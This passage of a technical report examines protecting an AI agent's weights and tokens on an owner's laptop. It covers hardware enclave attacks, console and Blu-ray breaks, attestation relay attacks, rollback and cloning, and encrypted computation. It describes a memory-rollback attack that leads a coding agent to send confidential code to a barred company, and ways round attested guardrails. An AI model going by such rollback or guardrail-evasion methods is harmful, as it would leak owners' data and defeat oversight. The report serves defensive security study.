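Like Arm's CCA, SEV-SNP relies on a memory ownership table, which a security processor inside the chip fills in when the computer starts. But the BIOS, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, helps configure the routes that data takes through the chip. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* identifies the underlying problem as untrusted software's ability to redirect the security processor's writes.

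The researchers sent those writes to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestations that described a harmless one.

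The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135, and thinks two older generations may also be affected. AMD can fix this flaw with new firmware, unlike the flaws behind TEE.fail and DDRop, and planned to give that firmware to server makers in December 2026. An owner who wants to attack the machine has no reason to install the update, so it protects a provider only if the provider refuses to send secrets to machines without it.

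### What the server attacks mean at home

De Meulemeester and colleagues tell users of everyday laptops and phones not to worry about DDRop. They are right about the owner's data, since most of these devices have no TDX or SEV-SNP to attack. But the mail assistant's provider still has a problem, because an ordinary laptop has no comparable place to hide the weights. If the provider required a workstation with TDX, the owner could open it in private and take as long as necessary.

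Consumer PCs once had memory encryption that resisted this kind of attack. The original SGX included a value that changed with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

Intel's older design encrypted equal data to different ciphertexts, and it let the processor detect when someone had replaced data in memory with an old copy. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. An agent's model needs the larger size. If a model has 8 billion parameters stored in half a byte each, its weights alone take up 4 gigabytes, eight times what the older design could cover.

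Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that AMD promised to restore TSME, a simpler form of memory encryption, on some home PCs through a BIOS update in July 2026. TSME would not stop an owner with root access.

### The Xbox One, designed against its owner

Game consoles show how well a device can resist attacks from its owner when its maker expects them. Console makers often sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business.

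Tony Chen of Microsoft says in his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the Xbox One's designers could not trust any data read from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory. 3mdeb's account of the talk, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), adds that they trusted only the main processor chip and assumed that an attacker could reach every pin on it. They did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory. They aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

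Several measures raised the price:

- A security processor on the chip checks each stage of the start-up software and rejects old versions.
- Each key is available only during the stage that needs it.
- The console re-encrypts a game under a different key before placing it in working memory.
- New system versions use new keys, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run the next.

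Microsoft cannot update the Xbox One's boot ROM, the first code its security processor runs, because it is part of the silicon. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the designers gave the ROM random delays and repeated checks to withstand several deliberate faults.

In March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of the boot ROM, about 12 years after the console's launch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the attack uses two precisely timed voltage faults. The first disables memory protection and the second diverts the processor into the attacker's code. Each succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts:

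1% × 1% = 0.01%

At one second per attempt, an attacker would need just under three hours on average. Finding the right timing was far harder and took millions of trial runs. The attack works on early Xbox One consoles, which Microsoft cannot patch. It lets the attacker run unsigned software at every level and decrypt games and firmware (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

### Blu-ray keys on an unpatched PC

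Blu-ray copy protection on PCs failed sooner, and without a physical attack. The 2023 Chaos Computer Club talk *Full AACSess* traces its history. The first version, AACS, relied on keys inside ordinary player software. Within a year of AACS's publication, someone had extracted keys from a player and written an unlicensed decryption tool. Each time the licensing body cancelled the extracted keys for future discs, people extracted new ones.

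For 4K discs, the licensing body required PC players to keep the keys in SGX. CyberLink's PowerDVD did so, but it also accepted computers without Intel's security fixes. These fixes come with BIOS updates. Computer makers took almost two months on average to release the updates, and many users never install them, so rejecting unpatched PCs would have shut out paying customers.

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes an attack on PowerDVD running on an unpatched PC with a known SGX flaw. The attackers extracted the PC's attestation keys, which let them run CyberLink's protected code outside SGX while presenting it as genuine. CyberLink's server accepted the false attestation and sent the disc keys.

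### A laser against a microcontroller

The RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, has a memory area for secrets and permanent settings that block debugging. Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack it in 2024, then fixed several weaknesses they found and released a revised chip.

Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on the revised version. The researchers opened the chip's package from the back, traced its faint light emissions to the circuit that controls debugging, and changed that circuit's state with laser pulses. They then read a secret from the protected memory. The laboratory equipment cost about $250,000, and preparing the chip destroyed its packaging.

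### Security as a price

The security of each of these devices depends on how much breaking into it costs compared with what an attacker would gain.

| Device | Power the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Years held | What one break exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server with TDX | Root and physical access with cheap tools | Under $1,000 for TEE.fail, $159 in parts for DDRop | About 3 before TEE.fail | Any secret that a provider sends in response to a forged attestation |
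| AMD server with SEV-SNP (Mior) | Root and control of the BIOS | A plug-in device such as a graphics card | Earlier attacks had already succeeded | The same |
| 4K Blu-ray player on a PC | Root | An unpatched PC | About 5 | Disc keys that work on other computers |
| Xbox One | Physical access, custom electronics and rare skill | No published figure; the design target was over $600 | 12 | Control of one console, but also games and firmware that many consoles share |
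| RP2350, revised version | A hardware laboratory | About $250,000 | About 2 from the first version's launch | One chip's secret, unless other chips hold the same one |

The Xbox attack took years of expertise as well as equipment, but the next person can reuse the published method. A laboratory can also spread the cost of its equipment over many chips, and equipment prices fall. Equipment for watching a server's memory bus went from an estimated $170,000 in 2020 to under $1,000 five years later, and many people keep a laptop for about that long.

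How many devices share a secret can matter more than how well each one protects it. Suppose an extraction method costs $1,000 to set up and $50 in labour per laptop, and a stolen secret is worth $20 to each of 1,000 people. If every laptop has its own secret, the attacker has to break into all 1,000:

1,000 × ($20 − $50) − $1,000 = −$31,000

If all the laptops hold the same secret, one break-in is enough:

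1,000 × $20 − $50 − $1,000 = $18,950

The hardware is identical in both cases, but only the shared secret is worth stealing.

Secret Network, a blockchain service for private transactions, stored the same key in the SGX enclave of every computer that helped run the network. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers bought one vulnerable PC in 2022, joined the network and extracted the key, which could decrypt all the private transactions on that chain since it began. The network then blocked vulnerable machines from joining, but it could not make the old transactions private again. Chuang and colleagues later obtained the network's master key with their interposer.

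The mail assistant holds both kinds of secret. The booking service can give each owner a different access token, limit its use and cancel it if it leaks, so a thief gains little. The model's weights, however, are the same on every laptop. The provider could mark each copy to identify the source of a leak, much as the Blu-ray system tries to trace leaked keys, but it cannot cancel weights that someone has already copied. A provider that wants to ship valuable weights must therefore ensure that breaking into even the least protected laptop it accepts costs more than the whole model is worth.

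### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's earlier exclusion of these attacks. Both companies designed these TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control who can touch the machines.

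Critics answer that the operator is one of the people a TEE is meant to keep out. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls physical access "exactly the threat model" for this technology. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker could reach a guarded server. Some customers use TEEs on machines that nobody guards. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses blockchain networks that anyone can join with their own hardware. It cites the developers of WireTap, an earlier interposer attack, who advised against using TEEs this way.

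The makers' exclusion is defensible for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, because a TEE still protects its data from other customers and from intruders who break in over the network. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI similarly says the technology can make attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted attack. On a home computer, the administrator is also the person with physical access, so the makers exclude the attacker the mail assistant's provider is worried about.

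Some TEE customers now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors in known locations. Both remedies work by ruling out machines like the owner's laptop.

### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

In November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a line of processors with built-in protection against physical attacks. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon with sensors to the back of the main chip. If someone removes or tampers with this second piece, the chip will not start. Ledger Donjon reached the RP2350 through its back. Versal TR is also better at detecting voltage faults, including faults on two supply lines at once. Attackers used voltage faults against the Xbox One.

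*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data centre networking and financial technology. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. The chips include AI accelerators, so a company could perhaps build a dedicated agent device around one, but they are not processors for ordinary PCs.

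A shield on the back of the chip also leaves the wires to external memory exposed. An agent device would still need to protect enough memory to hold a model, using encryption that varies with every write and detects when old data has been put back.

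## Attestation, stored state and the work a remote party does

Suppose the mail assistant's provider has found a TEE that costs more to break into than the booking service's token is worth. Before sending the token, the provider must still check that the owner's machine contains that TEE and is running the right software in it. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about both, so the provider does not have to take the owner's word.

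### From measurement to released secret

The exchange takes five steps:

1. As the hardware loads the program into the TEE, it computes a digest of the code, known as the measurement m.
2. The provider sends a nonce, a random number it will use only once. Inside the TEE, the program creates a new pair of keys and gives the hardware the public key and the nonce.
3. The hardware signs all three values with an attestation key that the owner's software cannot read:

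   evidence = Sign(attestation key, m, nonce, public key)

4. The provider checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the nonce and m with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the provider encrypts the token with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program in the TEE has the private key, so the owner cannot decrypt the token.

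Cloud companies can automate the last step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe key services that decrypt data only when the request comes from an attested TEE.

The nonce stops the owner from reusing old evidence, because the hardware must have signed after the provider chose the number. A signed timestamp would also work, but only if the TEE has a clock it can trust. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation, says that many TEEs have access only to a clock outside their protection.

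The certificates depend on the factory that installed the attestation key. Anyone who compromises the installation can forge evidence, and so can anyone who later breaks the hardware, as *Mior* showed.

The measurement covers only what the TEE contained at the start. *SinClave* (2023) describes attacks that use the configuration a program loads afterwards, and so leave the measurement unchanged. The mail assistant's memory is also loaded after the measurement, so the provider's check would not reveal an old or poisoned memory file.

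### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show that an agent's reply passed through a particular safety filter, or guardrail. The system is for developers who run agents for other people, such as Telegram chatbots, whose users cannot see whether the promised guardrail is on. The mail assistant's owner would be in the same position as these developers if the booking service demanded proof that the assistant still had its safety filter.

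The researchers ran OpenClaw in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE, with GPT-5.1 as the model:

1. A public program that contains the guardrail starts in the TEE, which measures it.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so its instructions stay secret.
3. A user sends a message, x. The agent works on it under the guardrail's supervision, and the program returns a reply, r.
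4. The program computes a commitment to the conversation, and the TEE signs it together with the measurement:

   d = Hash(x, r)

5. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code and d from the conversation, then checks both against the signed document.

The user's check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no internet connection. Producing the signed document takes about 98 milliseconds. Running the agent and its guardrail inside the TEE costs more time:

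| Task | In the TEE | Outside it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Replies to the safety test's messages | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Replies to the fact-checking test's questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The TEE also required a larger rented computer, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

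To test the checks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document or the reply itself. The user's check caught the change in all 210 trials. These trials confirm that the software compares the right values, but they do not test whether an attacker could break into the TEE.

A harmful reply can still come with a valid proof. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also keep trying in private until a harmful reply gets through. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, so Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions. The proof also leaves out any earlier replies the developer generated and discarded.

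The user can check the proof offline, but it still depends on Amazon, which runs the computer and whose hypervisor measures the code. A laptop's owner could not produce an equivalent proof without a TEE that some other company vouches for.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Attestation evidence often travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate containing its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, in which the server presents attestation evidence instead. The client then learns what software the server runs, but not which server it is.

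An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If the attacker has already broken into that machine's TEE, they can read everything the client sends. One compromised TEE could endanger every connection that relies on these protocols.

In a relay attack, the machine that receives the data doesn't need a TEE at all. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, explain how this works when the evidence vouches for a key that the server uses for many connections:

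1. The attacker obtains a copy of the genuine server's private key.
2. The attacker redirects the client to an ordinary computer, which sets up an encrypted connection and signs it with the stolen key.
3. The attacker gets genuine evidence for that key and passes it to the client, whose checks all succeed.
4. The client sends its data. The attacker reads it and forwards it to the genuine server, so the client receives a normal answer.

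In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the handshake, when the two sides agree on encryption keys. They proved with a formal analysis tool that none prevents relay attacks. The resulting vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

The affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar adds, in the abstract of a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits missed the attacks on Meta's system. Another product, Contrast, appears to be fixed as of version 1.16.0, since OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks*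 (2026) lists only earlier versions as vulnerable.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, and a third affected company, Privasys, switched to doing so in September 2026. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, has the TEE confirm that the server's key for the current connection came from inside the TEE. TLSLatch holds back the client's data until that check succeeds. For small requests, it took less than half as long as a method that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

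These attacks can harm the owner or the provider. If the mail assistant's model runs in a TEE on the provider's servers, an attacker could divert the owner's mail. If the provider sends weights to the owner's machine, the owner controls the network there and could divert the weights to a machine whose TEE they have already broken.

TLSLatch would not stop that owner, because a broken TEE can still set up a valid connection. The provider would need to know which machine it had reached. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving that the machine belongs to an organisation that keeps attackers away from its hardware. Such proof would protect the owner's mail on its way to a data centre, but home laptops would not qualify to receive the weights.

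### Sealing a secret for later

The provider does not have to repeat the exchange every morning. The program can seal the token, which means encrypting it so that only the same software on the same chip can decrypt it. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, describe how Intel's SGX does this. The processor derives the key from the chip and the program's identity:

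sealing key = Derive(chip secret, program identity)

The processor can derive the same key again after a restart, so the program can open its sealed file offline. If the owner alters the program, the processor derives a different key and the file stays closed. The file also stays closed if the owner copies it to another laptop, because that laptop's chip has a different secret.

According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the Enclave generates such a chip secret during manufacture, as a random number that it writes permanently into the chip. Neither Apple nor its suppliers has a copy.

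Requiring an exact software match would lock the assistant out of its own data after every update, so SGX also lets a program seal data for any software from the same developer. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an outdated program with a known flaw to get at the data sealed for it.

Apple uses a remote party to prevent this kind of downgrade on iPhones. A signature alone would let someone install an old system that Apple once approved, so the phone generates a nonce and obtains authorisation online (ISEC, *iOS Platform Security*, 2026).

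### Help at setup and help now

A sealed token must first reach the TEE. The booking service issued it, and the provider sent it after checking the attestation. The chip's manufacturer had already installed the key that made the attestation possible. All three are remote parties, but they finished their work before the owner disconnected the laptop.

Other decisions can be made in advance. In the IETF's "passport" model, a verifier evaluates a device's evidence and issues a signed result, which the device can keep and show to others later. The provider could likewise store a list of approved software, a spending limit or an expiry date on the laptop.

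A party that took part only at setup cannot respond to later events. If a researcher later publishes a flaw in the TEE, a disconnected laptop will still open the sealed token. That party also can't tell the laptop which of several genuine saved files is the latest.

### Ten uses and a restored file

Suppose the booking service puts an encrypted fare database on the laptop for offline use, and the token may unlock it ten times. The assistant runs in a TEE and seals a file containing the token and the number of uses left. After each use, it seals a new file with a lower number.

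The owner cannot read or edit the sealed file, but can roll it back by saving a copy of the first version and restoring it after the tenth use. The TEE accepts the copy because the right software sealed it on the right chip.

A hardware counter prevents this. The counter is a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the program raises the counter and seals the new value with its data as a version number. When the program opens a file, it applies one more test:

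accept the file only if its version = the counter's current value

After ten uses, the counter stands at 10. The first file has version 0, so the assistant rejects it.

The assistant has to raise the counter before it unlocks the database. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power between the two steps and get a use that isn't counted. With this order, an accidental power failure can make the owner lose a use, or leave the counter ahead of the last saved file so that the assistant rejects its own data. The provider could repair this remotely, but a disconnected owner would need another way to recover.

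The counter must also be stored where the attacker cannot restore an old value. *Opal* (2026), a design for storing a personal AI's memory on a company's servers, keeps the current count on the user's device because the company, rather than the user, controls the storage. If the count were on the company's servers, the company could restore an old copy of it together with the old data, even if the count were encrypted.

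*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* reports that commercial TEEs rarely give programs a suitable counter, and Briongos and colleagues note that SGX no longer does. When a program moves to a new computer, its counters stay on the old one unless the migration software transfers their values.

### Rolling back an agent's memory

Restoring an agent's old memory can also make it act against its owner's interests. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a memory file that approved an outside company's service for security reviews. An update then barred the agent from sending that company confidential code. The researchers restored the old file and asked the agent to submit confidential code to the currently authorised service. In all ten trials, it sent the code to the outside company.

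Of five existing defences, four failed in all ten trials, including one that signs every memory entry, and the fifth failed in seven. The restored file was genuine and contained no malicious text, so a content filter had nothing to detect. Restoring the memory also restored the old version of any signature stored with it.

ElephantAgent keeps a digest of the latest memory in a ledger that several TEEs outside the laptop maintain. Before each round of work, the agent checks its memory against the digest and stops if they don't match. The attack failed in all ten trials. The checks added 2 to 7% to the time for coding tasks, excluding variation in the model's own speed. But the agent must reach the ledger before each round, so it could not work on a disconnected laptop.

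### Running several copies

A counter may not help if the owner starts several copies of the program. SGX does not limit how many copies run on one machine, and they all derive the same sealing key. If the mail assistant checks the counter only when it starts and then counts uses in its own memory, ten copies started from the same sealed file would have 100 uses between them. Requiring every copy to raise the shared counter before each use would limit them to ten in total.

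Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 SGX applications and found 14 that were vulnerable to copying. Three of the 14 already used counters that stopped rollback. Password managers are among the programs at risk, because an attacker could use copies or old states to get around a limit on password guesses.

The same researchers had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects copies without outside help. Each copy fills a chosen part of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and measures how quickly it can read the data back. If another copy is using the same part, some of the data is gone and reading it takes longer. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed copies and false alarms.

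### How phones limit passcode guesses

Phones already use protected counters against people who physically hold the device. Apple devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a separate storage chip with "counter lockboxes", which hold data needed to decrypt the user's files. When someone enters a passcode, the Secure Enclave sends a value derived from it to this chip, which then takes three steps:

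1. It raises the count of attempts.
2. If the count exceeds the limit, it erases the lockbox.
3. Otherwise, it checks the passcode. If the passcode is correct, the chip releases the data and resets the count to zero.

The device counts each guess before checking it, so cutting the power after a wrong guess does not remove it from the count. With a limit of ten guesses, as on an iPhone, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit passcode.

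The same design could limit how many times an owner can retry a request that an agent has refused. If the model complies on 0.1% of independent tries, a limit of ten would hold the owner's chance of success to about 1%. The model would have to run inside a TEE with access to such a counter, since the owner could otherwise run the model directly and avoid the limit.

### Offline licences and renewable leases

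A provider can let the mail assistant run offline for a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which it must connect to renew its licence. If the TEE relies on the laptop's ordinary clock to measure that period, the owner can extend it by setting the clock back.

The assistant could seal the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. But the owner could set the clock to just after the sealed time each morning, so that the licence takes much longer to expire. Without a hardware counter, the owner could also restore an older sealed time. A clock inside the protected hardware would be better, although it would stop whenever the laptop was switched off if it had no other source of power. A licence for 300 sessions needs no clock, but an owner who rarely uses the assistant could keep it for years.

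When the laptop is online, a TEE can get the time from a server that signs its answer together with a fresh nonce. The owner can delay the answer but cannot change the time in it, because the program that checks the signature runs inside the TEE.

Microsoft proposes treating key release as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches an approved state. If the laptop's firmware turned out to have a serious flaw, for example, the provider could refuse to renew the lease until the owner installed the update.

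A one-day lease lets the provider cut off a compromised laptop within a day, but an honest owner loses the assistant after a day without internet. A 30-day lease lets the owner stay offline longer but gives a thief up to 30 days of access. The booking service can enforce the lease on an online token by rejecting the token after it expires, but the TEE has to enforce the lease on weights stored on the laptop.

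A similar mechanism can protect the owner. The IETF describes a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the device is healthy. The watchdog is meant to counter malware that blocks updates by preventing the device from restarting, which an agent that had gained root access could also do.

### Eight jobs and their local substitutes

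A remote party can do eight jobs for an agent or its owner. The table shows what could replace each one on a disconnected machine, assuming the owner cannot break the protected hardware.

| Job | Local substitute | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the attestation | Sealing, which opens a secret only for approved software; for the owner, a check with a phone | Well for software approved at setup, but it cannot allow for flaws found later |
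| Release keys | Sealed keys | Well, if someone delivered the keys earlier |
| Supply the time | A protected clock, or a limit on uses | Partly; many TEEs have no clock they can trust |
| Prevent rollback | A hardware counter | Well, but few TEEs have one |
| Detect copies | Chip-specific sealing, a shared counter or cache monitoring | Well against copies on other machines, less reliably on the same one |
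| Limit attempts | A protected counter that goes up before each attempt | Well, as phones show |
| Revoke access | An expiry date or a fixed number of uses | Poorly; access ends on schedule, even if a theft happens on the first day |
| Witness logs | A second device, or a sealed log tied to a hardware counter | Well for the owner, poorly for the provider |

Revocation is the remote party's hardest job to replace because the laptop has to receive new information. The provider could send a signed list of cancelled keys on a USB stick, but an owner who wanted to keep using a cancelled key would not plug it in.

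The provider cannot rely on a copy of the log that the owner keeps on a phone. A TEE could instead seal each log entry with a counter value, which would let the provider detect missing entries when the laptop next connects. The owner could still destroy the whole log or never reconnect the laptop, and then the provider would not learn what the agent had done.

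## Protection by cryptography alone

Trusted hardware protects an agent only if the owner cannot break into the chip. Cryptographers have looked for protection that needs no special chip, so that an owner could inspect every part of the computer and still not learn the agent's secrets.

### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed encrypting a mobile agent's function and letting the host run the encrypted version. Suppose the mail assistant's provider ranks flights with a formula whose weights, a and b, are secret:

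score = a × price + b × hours

Some encryption schemes let anyone add encrypted numbers without the key, because multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum:

E(m) × E(n) = E(m + n)

The provider can therefore put E(a) and E(b) on the laptop. For a three-hour flight that costs €120, the laptop computes:

E(a)¹²⁰ × E(b)³ = E(120a + 3b)

The laptop has calculated the score without learning a or b. But the score is still encrypted, so the assistant cannot tell which flight is best. Giving the laptop the key would reveal a and b, because the same key decrypts E(a) and E(b). The laptop has to send the score to the provider, which decrypts it and returns the answer. Even then, an owner who receives the plain scores of two different flights can usually find a and b by solving two equations.

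Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, listed three obstacles to the proposal: it worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, it could not give readable results to an untrusted host, and nobody had implemented it, so its speed was unknown. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, removed the first obstacle by allowing any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data.

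IBM's *Cryptographic security for mobile code* argues that the host can receive output only if someone places at least minimal trust in a third party. It proposes an independent service that performs some operations for the agent without learning anything about the encrypted computation. The service is remote, and the method is practical only for small functions.

### What homomorphic encryption costs

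Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before a slow operation called bootstrapping is needed to allow more. CKKS cannot directly calculate the exponentials and divisions in a language model, so programmers approximate them with polynomials.

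This research mainly protects users from providers. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key, while the server holds the model's weights in readable form. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to generate text, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several graphics processors. All three papers tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

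| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, an earlier method, as tested by Fan and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | One Nvidia H100 | 1,651.9 s |
| Themis, from Fan and colleagues | The same | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE | The same, plus two public tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | The same, plus two public tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Cachemir | Generate one token | One Nvidia A100 | 97 s |

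Yu and colleagues estimated their figure by timing the parts of the model separately. At that rate, a 200-token email would take more than five hours on a data-centre processor. The model's weights, prepared for encrypted computation, also take up hundreds of gigabytes.

To hide the model from the laptop's owner, the provider would have to encrypt the weights on the laptop and keep the key. This would probably be even slower. In Themis, most multiplications combine encrypted data with readable weights. If the weights were also encrypted, nearly all of these would multiply two ciphertexts, which takes more computation.

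Faster encrypted computation would not let the assistant act without the provider. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that the model's choice of next token also stays encrypted, so the program cannot simply look it up in a table before continuing. Even if the laptop completed an encrypted reply, the provider would have to decrypt it before the runtime could read the tool request inside.

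The provider would also need to check what it was decrypting, because an owner could send it an encrypted weight and claim that it was the model's output. Fan et al. and Yu et al. both assume that the parties follow the protocol, but a provider cannot assume this of a hostile owner. If the provider has to take part in every action anyway, it can keep the weights secret with far less computation by running the model on its own server.

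### The virtual black box

To act without the provider, the laptop would need a program that gives readable answers but hides how it produces them. Program obfuscation aims to produce such a program by rewriting an ordinary one so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, define the ideal as a "virtual black box". Whatever someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they could also work out by submitting inputs to the program and reading its outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A who has the code, there is an efficient simulator S that can only query the program P, such that:

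|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible

Here O(P) is the obfuscated program, and "1" stands for a yes answer to some question about P. An agent obfuscated this way would give its owner no more information than a model on a remote server does.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs built from random secret strings, α and β:

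C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

C is like a password check that returns a secret. D takes another program as its input and tests whether that program knows the password and the secret. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C. The answer is 1.
2. Replace C with a program Z that always returns 0. Running D on Z almost certainly gives 0, so anyone with the code can tell C from Z.
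3. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost never guess α, so C and Z both appear to return 0 every time. D does not help, because it returns 1 only for a program that already turns α into β.
4. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries do not, and the obfuscator has failed.

To extend the result to a single program, the proof joins C and D with a switch that selects which one runs. An attacker separates the two halves and runs D on the scrambled C. For programs written as logic circuits, the proof needs an extra step, because the scrambled C may be too long to fit into D's input.

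The result holds even if the obfuscator can run for unlimited time and has to hide only one bit. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but anyone who has a program that uses the key can recover the key, however the program is obfuscated.

These examples are contrived, as the paper acknowledges, and a language model does not resemble C and D. The proof therefore leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular model, but it means a provider cannot expect a general tool that turns any agent into a black box.

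### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from:

if C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, then O(C₀) ≈ O(C₁)

iO guarantees that the obfuscated program hides about as much as any other obfuscation of similar size would, but it does not promise to hide any particular secret. With unlimited computing time, an obfuscator could meet the definition by replacing every program with the shortest one that does the same job, choosing the alphabetically first if there are several. That shortest program might still contain a secret in readable form.

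For years, researchers did not know how to build iO from assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai changed this in 2020, and a later version of their work rests on three assumptions:

- Some systems of linear equations are hard to solve when a few of the answers are wrong.
- A certain problem about points on special elliptic curves is hard.
- Very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random.

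Schneier's blog post *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the theory but described simple calculations taking several days.

Newer designs try to reduce the computation needed by using lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that also underlie CKKS. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes one step at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster than before, but still calls iO "far from practical". Its proof also needs new assumptions that researchers have studied much less than the standard ones. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) discusses attacks on a related assumption and two ways to avoid them.

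*The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so anyone could run the program on all of them and record the outputs. Suegami also lists large gaps in the July 2025 software, which hid a fixed key rather than a whole circuit and may have used overly optimistic security settings.

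PSE's 2026 roadmap for the project, *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter. A language model needs far more. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits and a 128-token prompt takes 2,176. The obfuscated program would also have to perform billions of multiplications for every token it produced.

### Why software cannot count its own uses

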